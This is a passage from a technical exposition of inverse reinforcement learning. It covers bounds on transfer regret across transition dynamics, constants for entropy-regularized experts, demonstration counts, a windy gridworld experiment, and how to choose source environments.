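ε = ε̂ / (η σ_R λ(w)),

where λ(w) is the least eigenvalue of Σ w_k Q_k, again on rewards perpendicular to constants. Equal weights give the K-expert bound, and weights of ½ on two experts give the bound for that pair. The best choice of weights is therefore at least as good as either. In the two-state case it puts ½ on each of the two extreme environments and nothing on β = 0.1. Since λ(w) is a concave function of the weights, standard convex optimization can find this choice.

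If the learner controls the sum of the experts' regrets, weights are unnecessary. With that sum at most ε̂, the bound is ε̂/(ησ_R λ_K). An additional expert can only increase λ_K, so it never weakens the bound at a given total regret. In the two-state case, adding the β = 0.1 expert to the best pair lowers 1/λ_K from 5.3 to 4.4. (Keeping the total regret at ε̂ may require more data when there are more experts.)

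### Bounds for one target

Many applications don't need a guarantee for every transition law. In the earlier gridworld with wind, for example, θ₂ and λ_K are zero for any set of experts, so the bounds above are infinite. Yet the remaining ambiguity in the reward can be harmless in the target environment.

The same proof covers this case if we compare the experts with the target directly. Let Q_P be the projection onto the directions perpendicular to the target's shaping subspace, and let κ be the smallest number such that

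‖Q_P x‖² ≤ κ Σ ‖Q_k x‖² for every reward difference x.

The squared target distance is then at most κ times the sum of the squared source distances. If the experts' regrets add up to ε̂, the regret in the target is at most κε̂/(ησ_R). The number κ is finite exactly when every reward change that is harmless in all the source environments is also harmless in the target. For two experts, Rolland and colleagues derived this same condition for exact transfer to a given environment.

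Even when the reward is fully identifiable, κ can be much smaller than 1/λ_K, which has to cover the worst target. For the two-state target and two experts, the values are:

| β | κ for this target | 1/λ₂ for every target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 244 | 452 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 5.3 |

Villin and colleagues use similar quantities, but replace each projection with the curvature of the optimal value as a function of the reward. Unlike a projection, which treats all visible directions equally, curvature also measures how strongly behavior responds to a change in the reward, and so how quickly demonstrations reveal it. Their counterpart of λ_K is the smallest eigenvalue of the summed curvature matrices, restricted to the directions that at least one available environment can reveal. This eigenvalue stays positive even when part of the reward is unidentifiable, and their bound includes that part as a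 separate bias.

### Checking the assumptions

To use the two-expert theorem, we need to know θ₂, which depends on both source environments. If we estimate their transition laws from data, the error in sin θ₂ is at most

γH_γ √(|S|/|A|) · (‖P⁰ − P̂⁰‖ + ‖P¹ − P̂¹‖),

as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show. In the two-state example the factor in front is 9. At β = 0.1, sin θ₂ is 0.066, so the two errors must add up to less than 0.0074 before this inequality guarantees that the angle is positive at all. An error of about half a percentage point in one row of one matrix already exceeds that. Environments that differ a lot in the second angle are therefore easier to verify as well as more informative.

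The theorem holds for "every transition law" only if the exploration assumption holds in the target as well as in the sources. If the agent always starts in the same state, some transition laws never let it leave. Then ν_min is zero over the full set of laws, and so is the general lower bound for η, which is proportional to ν_min. A spread-out initial distribution avoids this problem under any dynamics.

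In the target, this condition only concerns the constant in the quadratic bound. A state that the agent can't reach there can't cause any loss, however wrong its reward is. The bound without curvature needs no exploration in the target, and combining it with the rhombus gives

SubOpt_P(r^E, μ̂_P) ≤ 2√(2ε̂/σ_R) / sin(θ₂(P⁰, P¹)/2)

for every P and any initial distribution in the target. The price is that the regret now shrinks only with the square root of ε̂.

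Exploration in the source environments is harder to do without, because a large angle between the shaping subspaces cannot make up for states that neither expert visits. Villin and colleagues allow for experts that do not visit every state by counting the rewards of unreachable states among the directions that cannot be identified from an environment. The missing information then adds to the bias for any target where those states matter.

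## How large are the constants, and what do experiments show?

All the transfer bounds weaken as σ_R shrinks, and the quadratic ones also weaken as η shrinks. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculated both constants for Shannon entropy and for the Tsallis regularizer with exponent 1/2. Their formulas use D, the largest distance between two rewards in the class, and R, the largest absolute value any of these rewards takes.

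### The curvature of the penalty

For Shannon entropy they obtain

η = τν_min/H_γ².

Pinsker's inequality implies that the entropy penalty within a single state is strongly convex with constant τ, if we measure the distance between action distributions by ‖·‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences. If we average two occupancy measures, the policy of the average is a weighted average of the two policies in each state. Every state where the policies differ therefore adds curvature to h̄, in proportion to how often the agent visits it. The proof keeps only the state where the policies differ most and assumes that the agent visits it as rarely as possible, which gives the factor ν_min.

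The factor H_γ² comes from converting differences between policies into differences between occupancy measures. Let m be the largest difference between the two policies in any state, and let ν₁ and ν₂ be the shares of time that they spend in each state. Two occupancy measures can differ because the agents act differently in the same states or because they visit different states, so

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁ ≤ m + ‖ν₁ − ν₂‖₁ ≤ m + γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁.

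The second step follows from rearranging the flow constraints, which gives ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₁ ≤ H_γ m. Strong convexity involves the square of this distance.

### The rarest action

As the one-state example showed, σ_R is tiny if some reward in the class has an optimal policy that almost never takes some action. An explicit value of σ_R therefore requires a lower bound on the action probabilities.

Under Shannon entropy the optimal policy is a softmax of q*(s, a)/τ. Each step adds a reward between −R and R and an entropy bonus between 0 and τ log|A|, so q* lies between −RH_γ and (R + τ log|A|)H_γ. In the worst case, one action is at the bottom of this range and the others are at the top. The smallest action probability then satisfies

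π_min ≥ exp(−RH_γ/τ) / [|A| exp((R + τ log|A|)H_γ/τ)] = exp(−2RH_γ/τ) / |A|^(1+H_γ).

The factor exp(2RH_γ/τ) allows for an action that changes the reward from R to −R at every step of the effective horizon. The factor |A|^(H_γ) comes from the entropy bonus over the same horizon.

The next ingredient is L, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of h̄. For Shannon entropy the gradient is τ log π(a|s), and its derivatives are at most τ/(ν_min π_min). The proof of the lower bound on regret needs L on a slightly enlarged set of occupancy measures, where probabilities can fall to π_min/2. After summing over entries, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour get L = 2τ|S||A|/(ν_min π_min). They then choose a step length of α = τ/(LD), which gives σ_R = τ/(LD) as long as τ < D. Written out, this is

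σ_R = ν_min exp(−2RH_γ/τ) / (2D|S||A|^(2+H_γ)).

Tsallis-1/2 entropy avoids the exponential. Its penalty is h(p) = −2τ(Σ √p(a) − 1), and the optimal policy is

π*(a|s) = (τ/(x_s − q*(s, a)))²,

where x_s is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The probability of a bad action now falls with the square of its disadvantage. Since x_s − q*(s, a) is at most (2R + 3τ√|A|)H_γ,

π_min ≥ 1/[(2R/τ + 3√|A|)H_γ]².

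The derivatives of the gradient grow like π_min^(−3/2), which turns the square into a cube:

σ_R = ν_min / (2√2 D|S||A| [(2R/τ + 3√|A|)H_γ]³).

For Tsallis entropy, the constant η = τν_min/(2|A|H_γ²) is somewhat worse than for Shannon entropy. With two actions, R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the smallest guaranteed action probability is 0.00026 for Tsallis and 10⁻¹² for Shannon.

A learner cannot simply choose the regularizer with the better constants, because the regularizer describes how the expert behaves. If a driver's mistakes become exponentially rarer as they get more serious, a learner that assumes Tsallis entropy would misinterpret the driver's choices.

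### The bound on the two-state example

Substituting these constants into the two-expert theorem gives the ratio between the guaranteed regret ε and the source error ε̂. For Shannon entropy it is

ε/ε̂ = 2H_γ² D|S||A|^(2+H_γ) exp(2RH_γ/τ) / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2)),

and for Tsallis entropy it is

ε/ε̂ = 4√2 H_γ⁵ D|S||A|² (2R/τ + 3√|A|)³ / (ν_min² τ sin²(θ₂/2)).

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour remark that these ratios tend to be large but don't evaluate them. The numbers below are not from their paper and are for the two-state example with its most informative pair of experts, where θ₂ = 35.8°. If rewards can take any value in [−1, 1], then R = 1 and D = 4. With γ = 0.9 and a uniform start, H_γ = 10 and ν_min = 0.05. At τ = 1, the ratio is 1.3 × 10¹⁹ for Shannon entropy and 1.9 × 10¹³ for Tsallis entropy.

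The true reward in this example lies between 0 and 1, and the entropy bonus is at most log 2, so no policy can have a regret above 1.69 under Shannon entropy. The bound is therefore informative only if the source error is below about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Double-precision arithmetic has rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ for numbers near 1, so a computer could not check this condition in the usual way. The bound without curvature in the target allows a source error about 400 times larger, but 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ is still below this rounding error. For Tsallis entropy, the quadratic bound is informative only if the source error is below about 10⁻¹³.

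A longer horizon makes the difference much larger. At γ = 0.99, the same formulas give about 10¹²⁸ for Shannon entropy and 10²⁰ for Tsallis entropy.

### Tighter constants for Shannon entropy

Much of the factor of 10¹⁹ comes from proof steps that we can improve. The arguments below, which are not in the 2024 paper, use the exact curvature of f*, the best regularized score as a function of the reward. Villin and colleagues do the same for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

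Let u be a change in the reward. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted total of u if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and let V(s) be the average of Q(s, a) over the policy's actions. The advantage is A_u(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Differentiating the softmax solution twice shows that the curvature of f* in the direction u is

(1/τ) Σ μ(s, a) A_u(s, a)².

For a better σ_R, note that A_u = u − (E − γP)V. The advantage differs from u only by a shaping reward, so its length is at least the quotient length d of u. The curvature is then at least d²/τ times the smallest entry of μ, and we can take

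σ_R = ν_min π_min/τ.

This replaces the factor 2D|S||A| in the denominator with τ, an improvement by a factor of 32 in the example.

For a better η, we expand the square:

Σ μA_u² = Σ μQ² − Σ νV².

The flow constraints and Jensen's inequality imply that Σ νV² ≥ γ Σ μ(PV)². Substituting Q = u + γPV gives

Σ μA_u² ≤ Σ μ[u² + 2γu(PV) − γ(1 − γ)(PV)²] ≤ H_γ Σ μu²,

because the bracket is at most u²/(1 − γ) for every value of PV. We can therefore use η = τ/H_γ. The constant ν_min has disappeared because a rarely visited state also contributes little to the distance between two occupancy measures. In the target, the quadratic bound then no longer needs the exploration assumption.

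The smallest action probability also has a better bound. An agent can always choose uniformly at random and collect the full entropy bonus, whatever state it is in. Two actions in the same state can therefore differ in q* by at most 2RH_γ, and

π_min ≥ exp(−2RH_γ/τ)/|A|.

This removes |A|^(H_γ). For the two source environments in the example, we can also calculate the smallest action probability of any optimal policy for a reward in [−1, 1]. It is about 0.0087, ten orders of magnitude above the original bound. The following table shows how each change affects the ratio for Shannon entropy.

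| Factor in ε/ε̂ | 2024 constants | Tighter general constants | With the calculated π_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/η | 2,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1/π_min | 9.9 × 10¹¹ | 9.7 × 10⁸ | 115 |
| Rest of 1/σ_R | 640 | 20 | 20 |
| 1/sin²(θ₂/2) | 10.6 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Ratio ε/ε̂ | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10¹² | 240,000 |

The last ratio requires a source error below about 7 × 10⁻⁶, which is demanding but no longer absurd.

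The new value of η also helps when we already know how wrong the reward is. For the negated reward in the two-state target, it lowers the quadratic bound on regret from about 2,300 to 11.4. The linear bound is still smaller there, at 3.0, but the quadratic bound is now the smaller one at distances below 0.4, up from 0.002 with the old η.

### An exponential factor that cannot go away

The tighter ratio still contains exp(2RH_γ/τ). An example with two states and three actions shows that, for Shannon entropy, no general bound can avoid exponential growth with the horizon, even if the second principal angle is large.

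One state is safe, and the other is a pit that the agent can never leave. The agent starts in either state with equal probability. In the safe state, action 0 keeps the agent there in both source environments, and action 1 sends it to the pit in both. Action 2 sends it to the pit only in the first environment. This difference is enough to satisfy the rank condition. The angle θ₂ is 46° at γ = 0.9 and 50° at γ = 0.99.

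Let the true reward be −1 in the pit, −1 for action 1 in the safe state, and 1 for the other two actions there. The learned reward differs only in giving 1 for action 1. Neither expert provides much evidence of this error, because an expert who wants to avoid the pit hardly ever takes action 1, whatever its immediate reward. At τ = 1 the source error is about 9 × 10⁻⁵ for γ = 0.9 and 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰ for γ = 0.99.

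Now suppose that every action in the target leaves the agent where it is. Action 1 is no longer dangerous, so its immediate reward matters. An agent with the learned reward chooses it a third of the time, compared with 6% under the true reward. The regret is 0.16 for both values of γ. The ratio of regret to source error is therefore about 1,800 for γ = 0.9 and 3 × 10³⁸ for γ = 0.99.

When R is much larger than τ log|A|, the exponent in this example is close to 2RH_γ/τ, so the exponential in the bound is nearly right for the worst case. We learn very little about the rewards in states that the expert almost never visits. The two source environments in the earlier example have no outcomes this bad, so the calculated π_min was much larger there.

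An example of this kind limits what any bound in terms of ε̂ can achieve, but does not show how much regret is unavoidable with a given number of demonstrations. The 2024 paper proves no such lower bound, and the later guarantees of Villin and colleagues are also upper bounds. The closest result is in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026), which proves that with n demonstrations, the squared error in the reward parameters cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n. This is a local minimax result for deterministic dynamics, and it assumes that some reward in the class explains the expert exactly.

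Each error is weighted by the curvature of the fitting loss at the true reward. Near that reward, regret in the source environment is approximately half the weighted squared error, so the result suggests a limit on regret when the dynamics do not change. It does not cover a change of dynamics, where the difficult errors are those that get little or no weight in the source environment.

### The gridworld experiment

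Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-expert theorem in 2024 on a 6×6 grid with four actions, one for each direction. Wind pushes the agent one extra step with probability β. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength, with β set to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. Increasing β makes the two environments differ more and raises the second principal angle.

Each of the ten runs used a new true reward, which assigned +1 or −1 at random to ten randomly chosen state-action pairs. The experts followed the optimal policies for this reward under Shannon entropy regularization with τ = 0.3. The learner received between 1,000 and 1,000,000 trajectories of 100 steps from each expert.

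The learning algorithm starts from a random reward and repeatedly solves the reinforcement learning problem in both environments. It raises the reward of state-action pairs that the experts visit more often than the current optimal policies do, and lowers the reward of those they visit less often. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour ran 30,000 of these updates, then used the recovered reward in two environments that the experts had never faced. One had a south wind with β = 1. The other had no wind, but each action's direction was rotated 90 degrees clockwise, so "right" moved the agent down.

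The results agree with the direction of the theorem. The recovered reward was closer to the true one, up to a constant, when the second principal angle was larger and when there were more demonstrations. In both new environments, regret was lower when the angle was larger, and the effect was stronger with the rotated actions. A reward that partly reflects the experts' habits may increase regret more in that environment, because repeating an expert's action takes the agent to a different place.

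In the experiments, the recovered reward also depended heavily on the random starting reward when the angle was small. This is expected from the geometry, because the updates barely change the reward in a direction that the two shaping subspaces almost share.

The experiment doesn't separate the angle's effect from those of the other things the wind changes, such as how predictable the agent's movements are and which cells the experts visit. A cleaner test would vary the angle while holding these fixed. The experiment also doesn't test whether regret grows in proportion to 1/sin²(θ₂/2), as the bound would allow.

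The setup also differs from that of the algorithm's convergence theorem, which considers rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1. In the experiment, the true rewards' absolute values sum to 10. To include them, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allowed the learner sums of up to 1,000, which they describe as essentially unbounded. A single entry could then be as large as 1,000, so R = 1,000. If γ were 0.9, the factor exp(2RH_γ/τ) alone would be about 10^29,000, making the guarantee useless in practice for this experiment.

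Even so, the algorithm needed a lot of data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour attribute this to overfitting, because the algorithm fits the observed frequencies of all 144 state-action pairs, including their random fluctuations. They suggest restricting the reward to fewer parameters. The amount of data needed also depends strongly on the task and the environments. In one of the 2026 experiments by Villin and colleagues, 100 demonstrations spread over ten environments were enough for a worst-case regret of about 0.03 in unseen environments.

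## How many demonstrations does a transfer guarantee need?

All the transfer bounds depend on a source error ε̂, which a learner must make small enough from finitely many demonstrations for the bounds to be useful. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour gave an algorithm that does this for any number of experts and worked out how many demonstrations it needs. Their 2026 work shows that, for a single expert and a restricted class of rewards, the source error falls much faster than the 2024 result implies.

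### The multi-expert algorithm

Suppose each of K experts supplies n demonstrations. For expert k, the learner computes the share of discounted time that the demonstrations spend in each state-action pair. This empirical occupancy measure, μ̂ᵏ, stands in for the true one. The learner then looks for the reward that minimizes the sum of the experts' regrets,

Σ SubOpt_{Pᵏ}(r, μ̂ᵏ),

among all rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

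This is a convex problem, because each regret is f* plus terms that are linear or constant in r. The gradient of the k-th regret is RL(r) − μ̂ᵏ. Starting from any reward in the class, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Solve the reinforcement learning problem for the current reward in each of the K environments, up to a small error.
2. Run each of the resulting policies many times and record its occupancy measure.
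3. Subtract each expert's empirical occupancy measure from that of the corresponding policy, and add up the K differences to get g.
4. Replace r with r − αg, where α is the step size. If the result lies outside the class, move it to the nearest reward inside.

The output is the average of all the rewards along the way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the experts' regrets under this reward add up to at most ε̂ if each expert supplies

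n = 128K log(6|S||A|/δ)/ε̂²

demonstrations and the algorithm runs for 256K²/ε̂² iterations. Each demonstration must also last at least log(16K/ε̂)/log(1/γ) steps, so that the missing remainder has little discounted weight.

The proof divides ε̂ into four equal parts, one for each source of error: sampling the demonstrations, sampling the simulated runs, solving the reinforcement learning problems imperfectly, and stopping the descent early. For the last of these, a standard result on online gradient descent shows that the rewards tried in M iterations are on average at most 4K/√M worse than the best fixed reward, which equals ε̂/4 for the stated number of iterations. The best fixed reward does at least as well as the true reward r^E, under which no policy scores higher than the experts, so there is no further error.

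The guarantee depends on the number of demonstrations through Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent samples differs from its mean, typically by an amount proportional to 1/√n. It depends only logarithmically on the number of state-action pairs because the reward class is limited to rewards whose absolute values sum to at most 1, so only the largest error in any entry of μ̂ᵏ matters.

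Even so, for the 6×6 gridworld with two experts, ε̂ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 25 million demonstrations from each expert and 10 million iterations. The guaranteed ε̂ also grows in proportion to the limit on the sum of the rewards' absolute values. In the 2024 experiment, a limit of 10 is just large enough to include the true rewards. With that limit, even the experiment's largest datasets, with a million demonstrations per expert, would guarantee only ε̂ ≤ 0.5.

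### From demonstrations to transfer regret

The two-expert theorem multiplies the source error by C = 1/(ησ_R sin²(θ₂/2)). Solving the formula for n with K = 2 and substituting the resulting ε̂ gives

SubOpt_P(r^E, μ̂_P) ≤ 16C √(log(6|S||A|/δ)/n)

for every target P, with probability at least 1 − δ. To halve this bound, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations. The bound without curvature in the target depends on √ε̂, so it shrinks only as n^(−1/4).

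In the two-state example with its most informative pair of experts, halving the true reward puts it in the algorithm's class. The tightened ratio of 240,000 still holds for this smaller class. Guaranteeing a target regret of 0.1 then takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ demonstrations from each expert, compared with about 7 × 10⁴² using the 2024 constants.

Part of this excess comes from C and part from the square root, which is pessimistic. For example, if an expert chooses once between two equally good actions, with τ = 1, then after n demonstrations the observed frequency of the first action is off by about 1/(2√n), and the error in the recovered reward is of the same order. But regret depends on the square of the reward error, so its average is about 1/(2n). The 2024 proof gives a looser bound because it bounds the effect of sampling error over the whole reward class at once, and this effect is much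 smaller near the true reward.

### A faster rate for linear rewards

In May 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the source error does fall as 1/n in a broad class of problems. They consider Shannon entropy and tasks with a fixed number of steps N, and allow continuous states and actions. The reward is a weighted sum of d known features,

r_θ(s, a) = ⟨θ, φ(s, a)⟩,

where θ is the vector of weights to learn. For the driver, the features might be speed, harsh braking and distance from the car in front. The learner again knows the dynamics, and minimizes the same objective as the 2024 algorithm does for K = 1. Up to a constant, this is

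L(θ) = f*(r_θ) − ⟨θ, φ^E⟩,

where f* is now the best regularized total over the N steps, and φ^E contains the totals of the features that the expert collects on average.

The learner does not know φ^E, so it uses the average over the demonstrations. If this average is off by Δ, the learner minimizes L(θ) − ⟨θ, Δ⟩ instead of L(θ). The sampling error changes the slope of the loss but not its curvature, which comes entirely from f*, a function the learner can calculate.

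Let H be the Hessian of L, the matrix of its second derivatives, at the best parameter θ⋆. If L were exactly quadratic, the tilt would move the minimum by H⁻¹Δ. We measure this shift in the Hessian norm,

‖x‖_H² = xᵀHx,

which gives more weight to changes in θ that would change the optimal policy more. A change that amounts to potential shaping has length zero. In this norm, the squared shift is ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ, and its mean over random demonstrations is exactly d⋆/n, where

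d⋆ = tr(Σ H⁻¹)

and Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature totals in a single demonstration. The number d⋆ is the effective dimension, which compares the noise in the demonstrations with the curvature of the loss. If some θ explains the expert exactly and the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, it equals τd. The expert's average regret under the recovered reward is then about τd/(2n), which reproduces 1/(2n) for the choice between two actions.

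### Keeping the curvature under control

The loss is not exactly quadratic. Far from θ⋆ it can be almost flat, and a small tilt might then move the minimum a long way. To rule this out, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a property called pseudo-self-concordance, which limits how fast the curvature can change relative to its own size. For any directions x and z,

|D³L(θ)[x, x, z]| ≤ (B/τ) ‖z‖ D²L(θ)[x, x].

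The left-hand side is the rate at which the curvature in direction x changes as θ moves in direction z. The constant B bounds the length of the summed feature advantages along any trajectory.

To prove the inequality, let Z_x be the sum of the advantages along a trajectory for the reward with weights x. As before, the curvature in direction x is the mean of Z_x²/τ, and its rate of change in direction z is the mean of Z_x²Z_z/τ². The inequality follows because |Z_z| is at most B‖z‖. Integrating it shows that moving θ by a distance s changes the curvature in every direction by at most a factor of exp(Bs/τ).

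Now let λ⋆ be the smallest eigenvalue of H, and consider the ellipsoid

‖θ − θ⋆‖_H ≤ ρ⋆ = τ√λ⋆/B.

Inside it, the curvature stays within a factor of e of its value at θ⋆. If the estimate θ̂ lies in the ellipsoid, comparing the slopes of the loss at θ̂ and θ⋆ gives

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_H ≤ 1.6 √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ),

which is the answer for a quadratic loss, apart from the factor of 1.6.

It remains to show that θ̂ does lie in the ellipsoid. We cannot assume this, but pseudo-self-concordance also gives an inequality that holds everywhere:

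ρ⋆(1 − exp(−‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_H/ρ⋆)) ≤ √(ΔᵀH⁻¹Δ).

The left-hand side grows with the distance between θ̂ and θ⋆, so this distance cannot exceed ρ⋆ if the right-hand side is at most (1 − 1/e)ρ⋆. A concentration inequality for random vectors shows that this condition holds with high probability once n exceeds a threshold roughly proportional to B²d⋆/(τ²λ⋆).

For the choice between two equally good actions, the constants in the proof give a minimum of about 300 demonstrations at 95% confidence. If one action is better by 5, the minimum rises to about 11,000, because the expert rarely takes the other action and λ⋆ is small. Near-deterministic experts therefore still cause trouble, but mainly through the minimum number of demonstrations. (The paper also has a bound without a minimum, which is larger by a factor that depends on the size of the parameter set.)

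The following table applies both guarantees to the choice between equally good actions, at 95% confidence. The numbers are not from either paper.

| Demonstrations | Average regret of the expert under the recovered reward | 2024 guarantee | 2026 guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.84 | 0.021 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.26 | 0.0014 |
| 100,000 | 0.000005 | 0.084 | 0.00013 |

### The lower bound and the cost of random dynamics

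As noted earlier, no other method can in general improve on the 1/n rate. More precisely, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that, in any neighborhood of a given parameter and for every estimator, there are true parameters for which the squared error in the Hessian norm exceeds

cτd/n

with probability at least ½, once n is large. Their proof uses a standard argument based on Fano's inequality. They place at least 8ᵈ candidate parameters in a small ellipsoid, far enough apart that an accurate estimate would reveal the right one. But the candidates lead to such similar behavior that n demonstrations carry less than a tenth of the information needed to tell them apart. The constant c is only about 0.00014, so the result settles the rate but says little about the exact number of demonstrations.

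This lower bound also holds when the dynamics are random, but the upper bound then no longer matches it. The effective dimension becomes

d⋆ = τd + (a term for the randomness of the dynamics).

For example, suppose an agent chooses between two actions, one that reaches a good state 55% of the time and one that reaches it 45% of the time. The only unknown parameter is the reward of the good state. If the true reward is 0, the expert chooses uniformly and d⋆ is 100τ, although d is 1. The learner estimates the reward from how often the expert reaches the good state, which depends mostly on luck.

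It would be better to look at which action the expert chose. Maximum likelihood estimation does this by picking the reward that makes the demonstrated actions most probable. Its effective dimension, converted to the same units, is τd even with random dynamics, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that it could match the lower bound. However, its loss need not be convex. In a two-step problem they construct, the loss is 1.29 at one reward and 1.48 at another, but 1.64 halfway between them, so gradient descent may stop at the wrong reward. Whether any algorithm can achieve the optimal rate under random dynamics and run in a reasonable time is an open question. With deterministic dynamics, the two methods are equivalent and this problem does not arise.

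### Coverage and new environments

The 2024 algorithm's guarantee on ε̂ holds without the exploration assumption, but converting ε̂ to a distance between rewards uses σ_R, which is proportional to ν_min. A single rarely visited state therefore weakens the guarantee for the whole reward.

The 2026 result replaces this assumption with the condition that λ⋆ is positive, which means that every change in θ would change the optimal behavior. If the same features occur in common and rare states, the learner can infer the reward of the rare states from the common ones. If a feature occurs only in a rare state, λ⋆ is small, which raises the minimum number of demonstrations and a correction term proportional to 1/n². The leading term of the bound stays at τd/n when the dynamics are deterministic. The condition λ⋆ > 0 can also be dropped by restricting the analysis to the directions that the demonstrations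 can reveal.

The Hessian norm removes the coverage assumption from the source bound by giving little weight to errors that rarely matter in the source environment, but coverage matters again when the dynamics change. Suppose the expert reaches a certain state in one demonstration out of 1,000. An error in the reward for an action in that state has about a thousandth of the weight it would have if every demonstration reached the state. In a target environment where the agent always passes through this state, the same error can cause about 1,000 times as much regret.

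Errors with no weight are worse, because the 1/n rate does not limit the loss they cause. The negated reward in the two-state example differs from the true reward by such an error. The 2026 paper mentions transfer only as a reason to recover the reward and gives no bound for a new environment. Such a bound has to compare the curvature in the source with that in the target, as Villin and colleagues do.

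Another result also concerns only the source environment, but the learner does not know the dynamics in advance. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) study adversarial imitation learning, where the learner alternates between finding a reward that separates its behavior from the expert's and improving its policy under that reward. After m practice episodes and n demonstrations, their objective is within order 1/m + 1/n of its optimum, up to logarithmic factors. The objective includes penalties on the policy and on the size of the reward, and the rate does not carry over directly to imitation without them.

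### Experts who are not optimal

In the 2024 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure how far the experts are from optimal by an error ε_mis, defined by

max over r in R of |J(r, μᵏ) − J(r, RL_{Pᵏ}(r^E))| ≤ ε_mis.

This compares the scores of the actual expert and an ideal one under every reward in the class. The guarantee then becomes

ε̂ + 2Kε_mis,

and it limits the regret of the ideal experts under the recovered reward. We can substitute this sum for ε̂ in the single-expert and two-expert theorems.

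More demonstrations do not reduce ε_mis, because they make the learner's estimate converge to the experts' actual behavior, including their mistakes. If a driver always brakes later than the true reward justifies, a million recordings only give a more precise estimate of that habit, and the learner fits a reward to it.

The expert can have a small regret under the true reward without ε_mis being small. For the algorithm's reward class, ε_mis is the largest difference between corresponding entries of the two occupancy measures, plus the difference in their regularization terms. Suppose two actions are equally good and an expert with τ = 1 picks one of them 55% of the time instead of 50%. The expert's regret is 0.005, but ε_mis is 0.055. With unlimited data, the learner would rate this action 0.2 better than the other.

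Transfer multiplies the error. With the ratio of 240,000 from the two-state example, a target regret of 0.1 would require ε_mis to be below about 10⁻⁷, even with perfect data. The theorem therefore cannot give a useful guarantee for human experts in this example unless their behavior follows the model almost exactly.

The 2026 analysis also covers an expert who differs from the model. In that case, θ⋆ is the parameter whose optimal policy is closest to the expert's behavior in KL divergence between trajectory distributions. The estimate approaches θ⋆ at the fast rate, but more data does not reduce the distance between θ⋆ and the expert's true reward.

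## In which environments should the expert be observed?

The guarantees so far take the source environments as given, but whoever collects demonstrations can often choose them. A robotics lab can change an object's weight or a table's friction in minutes, while every demonstration takes up a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues ask how a learner should choose the environments. Their learner has a finite set of environments that share one reward. In each of n rounds, it picks an environment and receives m demonstrations from an expert there. After the last round, it returns a single reward, which should have low regret even in the worst environment of the set.

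The other assumptions are the same as in the fast-rate analysis for one expert: Shannon entropy regularization, N-step tasks, known dynamics, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ^E. Regret is summed over the N steps.

### Information and regret

Let f*_P(θ) be the best regularized total for the weights θ under P. The information matrix of P is the Hessian of this function at the true weights,

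H_P = ∇²f*_P(θ^E).

The curvature xᵀH_P x measures how strongly behavior in environment P responds to a change x in the weights, and so how quickly demonstrations in P reveal the change. H_P is τ times the Fisher information of one demonstration, which measures how much the demonstration reveals about the weights. If P is a target environment, a small error x in the learned weights causes a regret of about ½xᵀH_P x.

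Let H_k be the sum of the information matrices of the environments that the learner picked in the first k rounds. The information gain of P is

g_k(P) = max over x of (xᵀH_P x)/(xᵀH_k x),

where x ranges over the reward directions that at least one environment in the set reveals. The gain is large when some error would be costly in P and the demonstrations so far have hardly measured it.

Write u = θ_k − θ^E for the error of the estimate after k rounds. The regret bound takes three steps:

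1. If the estimate is close enough, pseudo-self-concordance keeps the curvature of f*_P from changing much between θ_k and θ^E, and the regret in P is at most uᵀH_P u.
2. By the definition of the gain, uᵀH_P u ≤ g_k(P) · uᵀH_k u.
3. With probability at least 1 − δ, uᵀH_k u is at most β_k² ≈ 40(d⋆/m) log(3d⋆km/(τδ)).

Together they give

regret in P ≤ g_k(P) β_k².

The third step extends the one-expert analysis to environments that the learner picks based on earlier demonstrations. The effective dimension d⋆ is now at least τd_U, where d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the set reveals. If the dynamics and the starting state are deterministic, d⋆ equals τd_U. Since β_k² hardly changes with k, the bound improves over the rounds only because H_k grows and the gain falls.

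The two-expert theorem has the factor 1/(ησ_R sin²(θ₂/2)) in place of the gain. This factor is a product of three worst-case terms, which may come from different directions of reward space. The gain compares the target with the sources along one direction at a time, so a reward error that the sources measure poorly does not increase the gain if behavior in the target does not depend on that error. If we replace each information matrix with a projection, the gain becomes the constant κ from the bound for a single target. The bound that uses the gain also does not need the exploration assumption.

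### Choosing the next environment

The learner first cycles through all the environments. Once its estimate θ_k is reliable, it computes the gains with θ_k in place of the unknown θ^E and observes the expert each round in the environment with the largest gain.

A small example, not from the paper, shows why this helps. In each of ten environments, the expert chooses once between a safe option worth nothing and a risky option of unknown value. The risky option is A in nine environments and B in the tenth. The gain of the environment with B is one divided by the number of times the learner has picked that environment. After cycling through the environments for 100 rounds, the learner has seen ten choices about B, and the average regret in that environment is about τ/20. A learner that follows the gain alternates between A and B, so it sees 50 choices about B and the average regret there is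 about τ/100.

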